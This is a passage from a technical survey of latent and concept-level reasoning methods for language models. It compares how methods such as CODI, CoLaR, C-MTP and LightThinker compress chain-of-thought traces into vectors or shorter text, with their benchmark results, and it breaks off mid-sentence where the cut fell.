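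In *ConceptMoE*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on DLCM, criticize the DLCM comparison for roughly doubling the number of parameters. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. This let them match both parameters and computation. Merging tokens saved computation, which they used to widen the concept layers, and they removed some experts to keep the total number of parameters the same.

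Under these conditions, average benchmark scores rose from 35.6 to 36.4 for a model with 12 billion parameters and from 50.0 to 50.9 for one with 24 billion. These gains are about as large as DLCM's corrected gain, and extra parameters can't explain them. When Huang and colleagues converted an existing model with 90 billion parameters, merging tokens and using more experts for each concept raised the score from 40.9 to 41.3. A version that also ran eight of its layers twice scored 46.4 with about the same computation.

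Boundary placement clearly mattered in this design. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 36.4 with learned boundaries and 35.6 without merging, but only 34.2 with every two tokens merged regardless of content. NCP-ArchPreview merges every four tokens and still improves on its baseline, probably because it keeps all 32 token layers and adds the concept layers to them, so a badly placed boundary does little harm. ConceptMoE, by contrast, does most of its computation on the merged sequence.

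Huang and colleagues fix the compression factor before training. *One Model, Multiple Compute Budgets* (2026) extends their design by training a single model at several compression factors, so users can choose how much computation to use.

### Concepts with and without labels

All of these models write ordinary text and can reason in words like any token-level model, but the concepts that guide that text may not be expressible in words.

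For every concept that NCP-ArchPreview predicts, a researcher could record the 32 sets of probabilities over codebook entries. But the entries have no names, and no decoder turns a concept into a phrase. The researcher could look for a common theme in the passages where an entry is probable, but each entry covers only 128 of the concept's 4,096 numbers. The division into segments depends on how the numbers happen to be ordered, so a single idea could be spread over many segments. Even labels for every entry would not describe everything the token decoder receives, because the added residual connections carry the Concept Module's hidden states to it without passing through the codebooks.

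The decoder uses the predicted concepts when it chooses tokens. In one experiment, the team froze the whole network except for the codebooks and the small layers that compute the probabilities, which together hold 17 million parameters, or 0.2% of the total. Training these parts on mathematics problems raised the GSM8K score from 46.78% to 52.69%, and changes to them reach the output through the predicted concepts.

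A common method called LoRA, which adds a similar number of new parameters throughout the network, reached about the same score, 53.07%. On TriviaQA, training the codebooks raised the score from 40.28% to 49.47%, while LoRA raised it to 57.76%. The team attributes this gap to the network storing facts mainly in its other layers, which the codebooks cannot rewrite.

The Concept Module's states also contain information about upcoming words. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens at once and the main model checks them. Giving the draft model a concept state raised the average number of tokens accepted per check from 5.93 to 6.18. The increase was largest for code, at 7.6% on HumanEval. However, this experiment doesn't provide a readable version of the states.

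A reader can see which tokens DLCM has grouped into concepts, and so where it has detected a change in the text. The 16 layers that then process the concepts produce only hidden states, with no codebook or readout.

CoCoMix, a method that Meta researchers proposed in 2025, offers more to read. It predicts features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates a hidden state h as a sum of a few directions f_i from a large learned dictionary:

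h ≈ a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + … , with most of the a_i equal to zero

Because only a few features are active at a time, researchers can collect the passages in which a given feature is active and label the feature accordingly. In the pens problem, such a model might predict features labelled "subtraction" and "counting objects" just before it writes the second step. A person could check these predictions against the words that follow. This would help people oversee the model only if the labelled features determine its answer.

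A feature labeled "subtraction" may be active for refunds or falling temperatures as well as for subtraction in school problems, in which case the label is too narrow. The few active features also only approximate the hidden state, so some of its information has no label. Nor does the label "subtraction" show whether the model is about to write 29 or 28.

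## Compressing reasoning traces into continuous vectors

NCP-ArchPreview and CoCoMix add concepts to a model that still writes out its reasoning. Other methods keep the question and answer in words but replace the whole trace between them with latent tokens. These are difficult to train because, unlike the tokens of a written trace, latent tokens have no known correct values to use as targets. Coconut (2024), which many later methods build on, feeds the model's final hidden state back in as the next input. Training gradually replaces written steps with these states, and the model learns what they should contain without direct targets. Several other methods derive more definite targets from the written trace, using its hidden states, its averaged token embeddings or an image of its text.

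### Targets from hidden states

Cheng and Van Durme (2024), in *Compressed Chain of Thought*, trained a model to generate a subset of the hidden states from a full reasoning trace. They ran Llama-2-7B-chat over each question and its written solution, and saved the hidden states at every layer for a tenth or a twentieth of the positions. They then trained a copy of the model to produce these states one after another from the question alone. Each latent token takes as input the previous latent token's hidden state at layer 15, about halfway up the network. They trained another copy to write the answer from the question and the latent tokens.

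For the pens trace at a compression factor of six, evenly spaced targets would be the hidden states at the two full stops. Attention lets the state at the first full stop hold 36 and the state at the second hold 29. Cheng and Van Durme's selection program mostly picked punctuation and articles, and evenly spaced positions worked about as well as the ones it picked.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model solved 8.9% with no trace, 17.9% with one latent token for every ten tokens of the trace, and 31.5% with the full written trace. The latent tokens gave about 40% of the full trace's accuracy gain and cut the average time per problem from 8.10 seconds to 0.78.

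When Cheng and Van Durme gave the answering model the true selected states instead of generated ones, it did as well as with the full trace, even at high compression. But the true states came from a model that had read the finished solution, so the reasoning was already done. When the model had to generate the states itself, accuracy was lower, and adding latent tokens stopped helping at about one for every five tokens of the trace. Cheng and Van Durme suspect that approximation errors carry over from each latent token to the next.

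Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, set a target only at the end of the latent sequence. They trained one network on two tasks. In the first, it writes the trace and then the answer. In the other, it produces six latent tokens by feeding its final hidden state back through a small added network, and then writes the answer. Both versions put the words "The answer is:" before the answer. At the colon, the network is about to produce the answer, so its hidden states should hold whatever the reasoning has established. CODI therefore penalizes the difference between the two versions at that position:

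L_match = (1/M) Σ_l |h_l(written) − h_l(latent)|

where M is the number of layers and h_l is the hidden state at layer l. This term changes only the latent version, so the written version acts as a teacher. The latent tokens can hold anything that leads to the right state at the colon.

For this training, Shen and colleagues removed the last step from every written trace. If the pens trace ended with "36 − 7 = 29.", the network could copy 29 into the hidden state at the colon. Without that step, the hidden state has to contain what the network needs to subtract 7 from 36. GPT-2 trained with CODI solved 43.7% of GSM8K problems. It solved 31.7% when the last step stayed in, 24.5% without the matching term, and 19.1% when trained to answer without reasoning.

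### Targets from averaged embeddings

A transformer looks up a fixed vector, called an embedding, for each token before its first layer. *Think Silently, Think Fast* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CoLaR, a method that adds up the embeddings of each group of s consecutive tokens in the reasoning trace, divides the sum by √s, and trains the model to predict the next group's vector.

Dividing by √s keeps the vectors on the same scale. If s embeddings are uncorrelated, each with mean zero and variance v, their average has variance v/s, while their sum divided by √s has variance v. This matters because a single CoLaR model handles every compression factor from 1 to 5, and the user chooses one when asking the question. With averages instead, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 40.1% to 36.9% at a factor of 2 and from 26.8% to 20.6% at a factor of 5.

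CoLaR predicts a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the next vector e, and draws the value at random from that range. For school mathematics, the loss for each number is

L = average over ε of (μ + σε − e)² − α · ½ log(2πeσ²)

where ε is random noise, the e inside the logarithm is the constant 2.718…, and the second term rewards a wide spread. The average in the first term equals (μ − e)² + σ², so the loss is lowest at σ² = α/2 regardless of the problem. The spread therefore adds a constant amount of noise and does not record how many continuations are plausible, while μ learns their average, as in Base-LCM. This may be why a version with no randomness did almost as well, at 39.7% compared with 40.1%. A different loss, which lets the spread adapt to the prediction error, reached only 32.3%.

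Yerram, He and Choi (2026), in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, avoid predicting a vector. Their method, C-MTP, divides the trace into spans of s tokens and represents each span by the plain average of its embeddings:

z_i = (1/s) Σ_j E(c_((i−1)s+j)), with j running from 1 to s

Here c_1, c_2 and so on are the tokens of the trace, and E looks up a token's embedding. With s = 3, the pens trace becomes four spans:

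"3 × 12" | "= 36 ." | "36 − 7" | "= 29 ."

At each step, a small added network turns the model's hidden state into s probability distributions over the vocabulary, one for each position in the next span. The program samples a token from each distribution and averages the tokens' embeddings to form the next latent token. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy of the tokens in each span, so the model can choose between continuations instead of blending them.

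The average discards the order of the tokens. For the third span,

z_3 = (E(36) + E(−) + E(7)) / 3

and "7 − 36" gives exactly the same vector, although its result is −29. To continue with "= 29", the model has to recover the order from context. The question helps, since nobody can give away more pens than they have. Attention can also reach the hidden state that predicted the span, which had a separate output for each position. The same problem can affect single numbers. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, 12 and 21 have the same average when both digits fall in one span.

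Yerram and colleagues found no difference between dividing by s and by √s. This need not contradict Tan and colleagues, because each C-MTP model uses one compression factor and so never has to handle vectors on different scales.

### A target from an image

In *OneLatent*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2026) compress the reasoning trace into a single latent token. They print each written trace on a square image and feed it to DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads text from images. That model's final hidden state, a vector of 1,280 numbers, is the training target for the latent token.

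Training starts from the language-model part of DeepSeek-OCR and has three stages. The model first learns to write traces and answers. Next, one latent token replaces the trace, and a squared-error term pushes the hidden state used as that token closer to the image vector. In the last stage, the model trains only on answers. The model never receives an image as input, in training or in use.

Using an image gives every trace one target of the same size, but it isn't clear that the image matters, because Lv and colleagues did not compare the image target with a hidden state from a model that had read the same trace as text. The last stage removes the image target, and accuracy on GSM8K still rose from 20.4% to 24.8%, so the final latent token may no longer resemble the vector it learned to match.

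### Accuracy on school mathematics

The table compares the methods on GSM8K. All of them were trained on GSM8K-Aug, a set of 385,000 similar problems that GPT-4 wrote, except Compressed Chain of Thought, which was trained on about 9,000 problems. The reasoning traces in GSM8K-Aug come in two forms, one with only equations and one with sentences. The last column shows results for a model that writes out its reasoning, using the same base model and training problems.

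| Method | Base model | Traces | Tokens per latent token | Accuracy | Written trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed Chain of Thought | Llama-2-7B | Sentences | 20 | 15.1% | 31.5% |
| Compressed Chain of Thought | Llama-2-7B | Sentences | 10 | 17.9% | 31.5% |
| CODI | GPT-2 (124 million) | Equations | 4.2 | 43.7% | 44.1% |
| CODI | Llama-3.2-1B | Equations | 4.2 | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| CODI | Llama-3.2-1B | Sentences | 11.5 | 49.7% | 54.1% |
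| CoLaR | Llama-3.2-1B | Equations | 2 | 40.1% | 49.4% |
| CoLaR | Llama-3.2-1B | Equations | 5 | 26.8% | 49.4% |
| C-MTP | Llama-3.2-1B | Equations | 2 | 53.3% | 61.9% |
| C-MTP | Llama-3.2-1B | Equations | 4 | 40.7% | 61.9% |
| OneLatent | DeepSeek-OCR's language model | Sentences | About 30 | 24.8% | 40.5% |

CODI comes closest to its baseline. The gap is 0.4 points with GPT-2, which is too small to be meaningful on a test of about 1,300 problems, and 6 points with Llama-3.2-1B. With GPT-2, Shen and colleagues report compression factors of 3.1 for equations and 7.8 for sentences. These are lower than the figures for tokens per latent token because Shen and colleagues also count the two markers around the latent tokens. With Llama-3.2-1B, the time per problem fell from 0.73 to 0.27 seconds for equations and from 1.62 to 0.27 seconds for sentences.

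However, the written-trace baselines differ between papers, even with the same base model and data. Tan and colleagues report 49.4%, while Shen and colleagues and Yerram and colleagues both report about 62%. CoLaR's accuracy at a compression factor of 2 is 81% of the lower baseline but only 65% of the higher one. Tan and colleagues reconstructed CODI from its description because its code was not yet available, and their version scored 13.3%. With the official code, Yerram and colleagues obtained 53.0% for CODI and 41.2% for CoLaR, so CoLaR's reported lead over earlier latent methods doesn't extend to CODI.

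OneLatent's baseline is even less certain. Lv and colleagues give 40.5% for written traces in their main comparison, but their model scored 19.6% at the end of the stage in which it learned to write them. Depending on which figure is used, replacing the trace with one latent token either lowers accuracy by 16 points or raises it by 5. The largest compression factor they report, 87.4, comes from logic problems whose traces they had first used a language model to pad to nearly 800 tokens, which made them easy to compress. The "original accuracy" listed for those problems repeats OneLatent's scores on the ordinary versions, so there is no baseline for written traces on them.

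### Direct and indirect supervision

Yerram and colleagues compare direct and indirect supervision. In direct supervision, used by CoLaR, C-MTP and Compressed Chain of Thought, each latent token has its own target from the written trace. The targets are known in advance, so the model can train on all positions at once, and a longer trace produces more latent tokens. In indirect supervision, used by CODI and Coconut, the written trace affects the latent tokens only through what comes after them. The number of latent tokens is fixed before training, and the model must generate them one by one during training because each depends on the one before.

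Yerram and colleagues tested both regimes on three kinds of trace. The first has only equations, and the second has a sentence for each step. For the third, they had the base model solve competition problems from the MATH dataset and kept the solutions that reached the right answer. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B, with the number of tokens or latent tokens in brackets. CODI's MATH result is the best of three versions.

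| Traces | Written trace | Indirect (CODI) | Direct (C-MTP, factor 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 61.9% (27) | 53.0% (6) | 53.3% (12) |
| Sentences | 53.7% (70) | 47.8% (6) | 43.5% (34) |
| The model's own solutions | 23.8% (350) | 9.9% (10) | 7.4% (164) |

With equations, the two regimes were about equally accurate, and neither was consistently better across base models and tests. Direct supervision was faster, with a training step taking 343 milliseconds for C-MTP and 822 for CODI. In one comparison with equal training time, C-MTP could therefore use 100,000 problems and CODI only 50,000. C-MTP scored 29.2% on GSM8K and CODI scored 20.9%, even though C-MTP was compressing four tokens into one.

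C-MTP also did better on unfamiliar types of problem. Just 100 arithmetic templates, such as a × b followed by a division, cover 53.3% of GSM8K-Aug. Yerram and colleagues trained on half of the templates and tested on the other half. In one split of the three-step problems, C-MTP scored 42.9% on the unfamiliar templates and CODI scored 27.1%. They conclude that CODI overfits to the templates it has seen. But CODI also scored lower on familiar templates, with 41.9% compared with C-MTP's 56.5%, so part of the gap may reflect weaker learning from a smaller set of problems.

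When the traces were written in sentences, CODI, which is supervised indirectly, did better than C-MTP. CODI has only six latent tokens for every trace, so it has to drop the filler, while C-MTP has to predict the filler along with everything else. C-MTP also trains on spans from correct traces but continues from its own spans at inference, so one wrong number can make the rest of the trace wrong.

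Both regimes did badly on the model's own solutions. On Llama-3.2-1B, C-MTP kept 31% of the accuracy achieved with written traces, and CODI kept 42%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, where written traces reached 52.8% accuracy, both kept about 27% of that accuracy. CODI did worse with 20 latent tokens than with 10 on both models. Yerram and colleagues conclude that simplified traces make latent reasoning look more useful than it is, and they recommend models that switch between latent tokens and words.

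Long traces may not be the only cause of the drop. MATH has 7,500 training problems, compared with 385,000 in GSM8K-Aug, and the filter removed the MATH problems the model could not solve. The latent methods therefore had to learn a new way of reasoning from a few thousand examples. When trained on 50,000 examples, CODI scored only 20.9% on GSM8K, so it needs a lot of data even for easy problems. The written baseline had almost nothing to learn, since Llama-3.2-1B scored 24.0% before training on its own solutions and 23.8% afterwards. Training the latent methods on several hundred thousand realistic traces would show how much of the drop comes from the traces themselves.

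### Harder problems and larger models

The main results for a larger model come from Tan and colleagues, who trained CoLaR at a compression factor of 2 on Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They tested it on GSM8K, on 500 problems from MATH, and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Test | Parameters | Written trace | CoLaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 billion | 47.5% | 40.4% |
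| GSM8K | 8 billion | 76.5% | 70.8% |
| MATH | 1 billion | 28.6% | 19.8% |
| MATH | 8 billion | 54.6% | 45.8% |
| GPQA | 1 billion | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| GPQA | 8 billion | 35.7% | 32.4% |

CoLaR loses 8.8 points on MATH at both model sizes, which is a smaller share of the larger model's accuracy. With the larger model, it kept 84% of the score achieved with written reasoning, far more than C-MTP and CODI kept with their smaller models. The written traces in this test averaged about 170 tokens, at most half as long as those Llama-3.2-1B wrote for Yerram and colleagues, which probably explains some of the difference. Guessing gives 25% on GPQA, so the smaller model's results on it are uninformative.

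Reinforcement learning on the latent tokens raised the larger CoLaR model to 52.4% on MATH and 37.5% on GPQA. The GPQA score is 1.8 points higher than the written-trace model's, but that model did not get the same extra training. The difference could also be due to chance, since the test has only a few hundred questions.

Outside mathematics, Yerram and colleagues compared CODI with written traces on CommonsenseQA, using Qwen2.5-1.5B. CODI scored 77.1% with six latent tokens, and the written traces scored 74.4% with an average of 79 tokens. The questions mostly test knowledge, and the comparison does not include a model that answers immediately, so it is unclear how much latent reasoning they required.

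Latent tokens have also done better than written traces on ProsQA, a set of artificial logic problems. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, quote GPT-2 results of 97.0% with Coconut, 77.5% with a written trace and 76.7% with no trace. OneLatent reached 97.8% with its single latent token. But a written trace barely helps GPT-2 on ProsQA, so these results are weak evidence that latent tokens would do better on tasks where written reasoning helps. On ProntoQA, a similar set, GPT-2 already scores 93.8% with no trace.

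The evidence beyond school arithmetic is therefore mixed. Performance drops on harder mathematics range from moderate to severe, and the good results come from tasks that need little exact calculation. No model in these experiments has more than 8 billion parameters, and the written traces average a few hundred tokens at most, while current reasoning models often write thousands.

### Fewer passes through the network

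A model that writes a 25-token trace makes 25 passes through its layers before it answers, while a model that uses six latent tokens makes six. Cheng and Van Durme show that if each layer performs one step, a task with D consecutive steps needs about D/L extra latent tokens on a network with L layers. Their result requires the model to produce the latent tokens in sequence, so that each pass continues from the one before.

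Their experiments with pause tokens, which are identical filler tokens that the model processes all at once, support this. Adding one pause token for every ten tokens of the trace raised accuracy on GSM8K only from 8.9% to 9.9%, while the same number of latent tokens, produced in sequence, raised it to 17.9%. However, the latent tokens also had training targets from the trace, so the extra passes may not account for the whole difference.

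Reasoning in fewer steps does not necessarily reduce accuracy. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2025) treat reasoning as a network of small operations. A written trace performs them one at a time, so its length grows with the number of operations. A latent vector can hold several results at once, so the number of latent steps need only grow with the longest chain of operations that depend on each other. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but these fit into three rounds if pairs are added in parallel. Latent steps can't shorten the pens problem this way, because the subtraction uses the result of the multiplication.

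This proof shows what a large enough network could compute, but not whether training would produce such a network. The network may have to grow with the number of operations. Xu and Sato also prove that written traces have an advantage. The model chooses their tokens randomly, which lets it estimate quantities too hard to calculate exactly, such as the number of solutions to a large puzzle.

Training may be the tighter limit. Shen and colleagues found that CODI's accuracy on GSM8K peaked at six latent tokens and fell with more, even though more tokens allow more computation. They point out that the training signal from the answer must pass back through every later latent token to reach the first. In *Chain Of Thought Compression*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for problems that have no shortcut. Skipping intermediate steps forces the model to learn how a large set of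 inputs jointly determines a result, and the learning signal for such combinations shrinks exponentially. When they matched the latent tokens to the intermediate results, the model was about as accurate as with written traces and 54.4 times as fast.

### Blurred values

When several tokens share one vector, the model may lose exact numbers or their order. C-MTP's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 53.3% with two-token spans to 46.5% with three and 40.7% with four. Longer spans also mean fewer passes, so this trend alone can't separate the effect of lost information from that of fewer passes.

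On CommonsenseQA, C-MTP scored 70.7% with two-token spans and 71.0% with five-token spans, although the number of latent tokens fell from 44 to 18. Fewer passes and less precise vectors did not reduce accuracy when the trace contained no exact values. Yerram and colleagues conclude that errors spread mainly through precise tokens such as numbers.

C-MTP's mistakes fit this explanation. Its equations were usually valid at the start of a trace but less often towards the end, especially with spans of four. One trace contained "3*3=99", where the model had filled both positions of a span with a 9. This could happen because C-MTP draws the tokens of a span independently, as NCM does with the codes at a single level. Yerram and colleagues attribute another error, "21/12=1", to averaging, which they say made the two numbers identical.

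Results on GSM-Hard give some reason to doubt that blurred values are the main cause of the loss. GSM-Hard contains GSM8K problems with larger numbers, which should be harder to keep exact, so if blurring were the main cause, C-MTP should keep less of the written-trace score there than on GSM8K. With spans of four, it scored 9.3% on GSM-Hard, compared with 14.2% for written traces. That is 65% of the written score, close to the 66% it kept on GSM8K. The comparison is rough because few models solve many GSM-Hard problems.

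### Errors that are no longer rounded away

Choosing a token works like rounding. If a model gives 36 a probability of 0.99, its score for 36 is at least ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, above the score of any other token. A small disturbance in the hidden state won't change the choice, and the next step receives exactly the same token as before. A latent token passes the disturbance on. Zou and colleagues derive the average squared error after M latent steps as

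dσ² · (1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²)

where d is the length of the vector, σ² is the variance of the noise that each step adds to each number, and L is the factor by which a step stretches an existing error. After six steps, the total is 3.8 times the noise of a single step if L is 0.9 and 10.2 times if L is 1.1.

Zou and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to GPT-2 models. With written traces, accuracy stayed level until the noise reached a threshold and then fell sharply. With Coconut's latent tokens, accuracy began to fall as soon as noise was added, and it fell faster on GSM8K than on ProsQA. Hwang and colleagues saw the same difference with sentence vectors, which withstood noise better when the model turned each one into words and then back into a vector.

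Tests with added noise show that latent tokens are fragile, but not that the model's own errors are large enough to matter. On GSM8K, Coconut scored 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for written traces. CODI scored 43.7% with the same base model and the same number of unrounded latent tokens, so most of Coconut's loss at this length must come from its training rather than from such errors.

C-MTP is a useful test of rounding because it rounds each latent token to an average of real token embeddings, which removes small errors at every step. At a compression factor of 2, it scored 12 points higher on GSM8K than CoLaR, which uses similar vectors but doesn't round them. The two methods also use different losses, so rounding may explain only part of the gap.

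Rounding cannot correct a wrong token. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs, uses 3 for breakfast and 4 for muffins, and sells the rest for $2 each. The answer is $18. C-MTP's trace was 16 − 3 = 13, 13 × 4 = 52, 52 − 16 = 36, 36 × 2 = 72. All four equations are valid, but the model multiplied by the 4 eggs instead of subtracting them, and the later steps built on that mistake.

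## Traces that mix written text with compressed steps

C-MTP lost accuracy mainly on numbers and other exact values, and very little on ordinary prose. That is a reason to compress only part of a trace and leave the rest in words. The two bare equations of the pens trace have almost no prose to compress, so the illustrations below use a wordier version:

"There are 3 boxes of 12 pens each, so 3 × 12 = 36. Taking away the 7 pens leaves 36 − 7 = 29."

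It has 32 tokens, 16 in each sentence, if "let's" counts as two.

### Deleting words

The plain-text baseline for all these methods is to leave words out. Xia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TokenSkip*, had a model solve training problems in writing and kept the traces that reached the right answer. A small classifier, which had learned from GPT-4's labels which words in a text matter, then scored every token. Equations scored high, and connectives such as "so" and "since" scored low. Xia and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring tokens and fine-tuned the model on what remained. Each training example states the share of tokens to keep, between 50% and 100%, so the user can choose a share later. At 50%, the pens trace might become (as an illustration):

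"3 boxes 12 pens 3 × 12 = 36 take 7 36 − 7 = 29"

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 86.2% of GSM8K problems with full traces, which averaged 213 tokens. Its accuracy fell to 82.5% with an average of 150 tokens and 78.2% with 113. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct lost less than 0.4 percentage points when its traces shrank from 313 tokens to 181. The fine-tuning matters, because cutting Llama's traces off at about half their length reduced its accuracy to 7.0%.

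A person can follow the shortened traces with a little effort. Xia and colleagues also had Llama expand one back into full sentences. The expansion was correct, but it included formulas, such as M = D − 5, that were not in the original trace. It is therefore a new explanation that fits the remaining words, and it can't show which words the model skipped.

TokenSkip seems to work less well on long traces. *Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) cites two re-evaluations in which it lost more than 20 points on long traces. *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (2025) reports that TokenSkip can delete tokens the model needs in order to conclude, after which the model no longer ends its reasoning properly.

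### Stock phrases as single tokens

Zhao and colleagues shorten traces without removing any words. They divide the tokens of a trace into two kinds. Structural tokens belong to stock phrases, such as "Wait, hold on" or "Let me try", that organize the reasoning. Organic tokens carry the content of the problem, such as expressions and intermediate results. The difference should show up in the entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain the model is about the next token:

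H = − Σ_v p(v) log₂ p(v)

The entropy is 0 if one token is certain and 1 if two tokens are equally likely. Once a stock phrase has begun, the rest should be easy to predict, so a full pass through the network for each remaining token is mostly wasted.

In 10,000 traces from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, tokens that continued a stock phrase had an average entropy of 1.03 bits, compared with 1.27 bits for tokens outside such phrases. That gap is small for two supposedly distinct kinds of token, but it is much wider for long phrases. In phrases of 16 tokens or more, entropy was 79% lower than outside stock phrases.

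To find the phrases, Zhao and colleagues repeatedly merged tokens that often occur side by side in the model's own traces. They filtered out merges that were unlikely to be reasoning phrases and added the 250 most frequent remaining ones to the vocabulary as "supertokens". They then fine-tuned a few of the model's layers to make it use the supertokens. Each supertoken stands for one fixed string, so the tokenizer can recover the original text exactly. In the pens trace, ", so" and "Now, let's" could each become one supertoken, which would shorten the trace from 32 tokens to 28 and keep every word.

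The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 10,046 | 9,379 | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11,638 | 10,910 | 72.7% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 6,541 | 5,789 | 56.4% | 55.9% |

The traces became 8.1% shorter on average. The same fine-tuning without supertokens changed their length by less than 0.5%, so the reduction comes from the new vocabulary.

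The evidence that accuracy is unchanged is weaker than the averages suggest. Only three of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark were demonstrably within 2 points of the original accuracy. Eleven were inconclusive, many because the AIME competition sets have only 30 problems. In the remaining one, the DeepSeek model fell from 78.1% to 74.8% on MATH-500. Zhao and colleagues do not explain this loss, but the model they fine-tuned without supertokens scored 75.2% there, so most of the drop probably comes from the fine-tuning.

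Supertokens can't save much more than this, because the phrases cover only about 15% of the tokens. When Zhao and colleagues dropped the filter and allowed merges of digits and punctuation, the possible saving rose to 17.7%, but the model wrote 25% more and its accuracy fell from 63% to 40%. Many short strings now had two tokenizations, and the model divided its probability between them.

### Compressing a step after writing it

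*LightThinker* (2025) presents a model that writes each reasoning step in full, condenses it into a few vectors, and then continues without the original text. The main aim is to save memory. A transformer stores data for every earlier token at every layer so that attention can use it. With a 32-billion-parameter model and 10,000 tokens, this data takes up about as much memory as the model itself.

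The training data are long reasoning traces with seven or nine special "cache tokens" after each paragraph. An attention mask lets the cache tokens attend to the question, the earlier cache tokens and the step just written. The next step can attend to the question and the cache tokens, but not to the written steps before it. The loss is computed only on the words, so the model learns what to store in the cache tokens without direct targets, as Coconut does with its latent tokens.

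Suppose each sentence of the pens trace is a step. The model writes the first sentence, stores it in seven cache tokens and drops the sentence's 16 tokens from the context. It then has to recover 36 from the cache tokens to write "36 − 7". The model still writes all 32 tokens, so a program can log the full trace.

The method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B than on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen, average accuracy over four tests went from 62.9% to 62.8%, the peak number of tokens in the context fell by 70%, and the tests took 26% less time. Llama saved as much memory, but its accuracy fell from 71.3% to 66.9% and it was only 1% faster. Qwen wrote just 15% fewer tokens and Llama 13% fewer, so both still had to generate most of the tokens. In a timing test, the gain in speed increased with output length, from 1% to 4% for outputs of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens to 44% for outputs of 32,000.

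Numbers were again the weak point. In one GSM8K problem, the model worked out 8,000, 4,000 and 24,000 and reached the right answer in its reasoning, but then wrote 4,000 in the wrong place in its final solution, apparently because the cache tokens had lost the 8,000. *LightThinker* describes such errors as frequent on GSM8K. The log records exactly what the model wrote, including the 8,000, but doesn't show which values later steps could still use.

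In the follow-up, *LightThinker++*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that compressing steps into vectors loses details irreversibly. Their model instead writes a short summary of each finished step, which replaces the full step in the context. If it needs a detail later, it can restore the original text and then switch back to the summary. With settings that favour speed, the largest context was 69.9% smaller and accuracy matched the baseline. With settings that favour quality, it was 45% smaller and accuracy rose by 2.42 points. Written summaries therefore saved as much memory as the vectors had, and a person can read everything that later steps draw on, although the model has to generate extra tokens to write the summaries.

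### Choosing which words to compress

LightThinker compresses every step, including its numbers. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, let the model decide a few tokens at a time what to compress:

1. A one-layer decoder reads the main model's hidden state and drafts the next few tokens, for a span of at most five.
2. A gate gives each drafted token a confidence score. It accepts the longest run of tokens, counted from the start of the draft, whose scores all exceed a threshold.
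3. A compressor turns the accepted run into one vector, which the main model takes as its next input. If the gate accepts nothing, the main model writes a token as usual.

In training, a drafted token counts as reliable if it is among the main model's three most likely tokens and the main model's first choice is among the decoder's top three. The gate therefore measures how predictable a token is, which is not quite the same as how little it matters. Results of calculations are usually hard to predict and stay in words, but in one published example the gate let "20 *" through. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the whole system with a reward of

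1 − 0.01 × (number of tokens the main model writes)

for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

As an illustration, the pens trace might become the following, with one vector in place of each bracketed span:

"[There are] 3 [boxes of] 12 [pens each, so] 3 × 12 = 36 [. Now, let's] [take away the] 7 [pens:] 36 − 7 = 29."

This leaves 14 tokens as words and adds six vectors. The decoder writes each span in words before the compressor replaces it, so a log could also include the bracketed text. As with LightThinker, the main model would have only the vectors for that text.

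On Llama-3.2-1B, average accuracy over four school mathematics tests fell from 56.9% with full traces to 54.1%, and average length fell by 58.4%, from 62.1 tokens to 25.9. The average loss looks small because it includes an easy test on which both versions scored about 97%. On GSM8K alone, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 46.5%. Xie and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the lengths they report include the vectors. If the lengths exclude them, the number of passes through the network fell by less than 58.4%.

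To show that it matters which words are compressed, Xie and colleagues used the same compressor on Qwen3-4B in two ways. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, the model scored 54.7% with written traces. Compressing random spans reduced this to 17.3%, while compressing everything except the numbers reduced it only to 51.8%. But the first method kept about 30% of the original length and the second about 80%, so some of the difference must come from the amount of compression.

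They also added a gate to Latent-GRPO, a method that trains latent reasoning with reinforcement learning. Here the gate chooses between writing a token and producing a vector that stands for two or three tokens. The table shows average results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, two AIME competitions and GPQA.

| Method | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Written traces with reinforcement learning | 37.5% | 5,466 |
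| Latent-GRPO | 41.7% | 1,649 |
| Latent-GRPO with a gate | 43.4% | 1,546 |

These traces are much longer than the ones on which CODI and C-MTP did badly, and the latent versions beat the written one. The gate contributed 1.7 of the 5.9 points.

A run on Llama-3.2-1B suggests that reinforcement learning shifts a model towards words unless the reward penalizes them, even when the extra words do not improve accuracy. With a reward for accuracy alone, the share of positions written in words rose from 26% to 83%. Xie and colleagues also trained a version whose reward penalized extra words, to hold it to a target share of vectors. It wrote 33% of its positions in words and scored 77.1% on GSM8K, compared with 77.3% for the version rewarded only for accuracy.

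### Codes for the start of the trace

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Token Assorted*, replace the beginning of a trace with discrete codes and leave the rest in words. They first train an autoencoder with a codebook. For mathematics, the encoder turns each chunk of 16 tokens into a vector x, and the program replaces x with the nearest of 1,024 codebook entries, e. A decoder then tries to reproduce the 16 tokens from e and a vector for the question. The loss is

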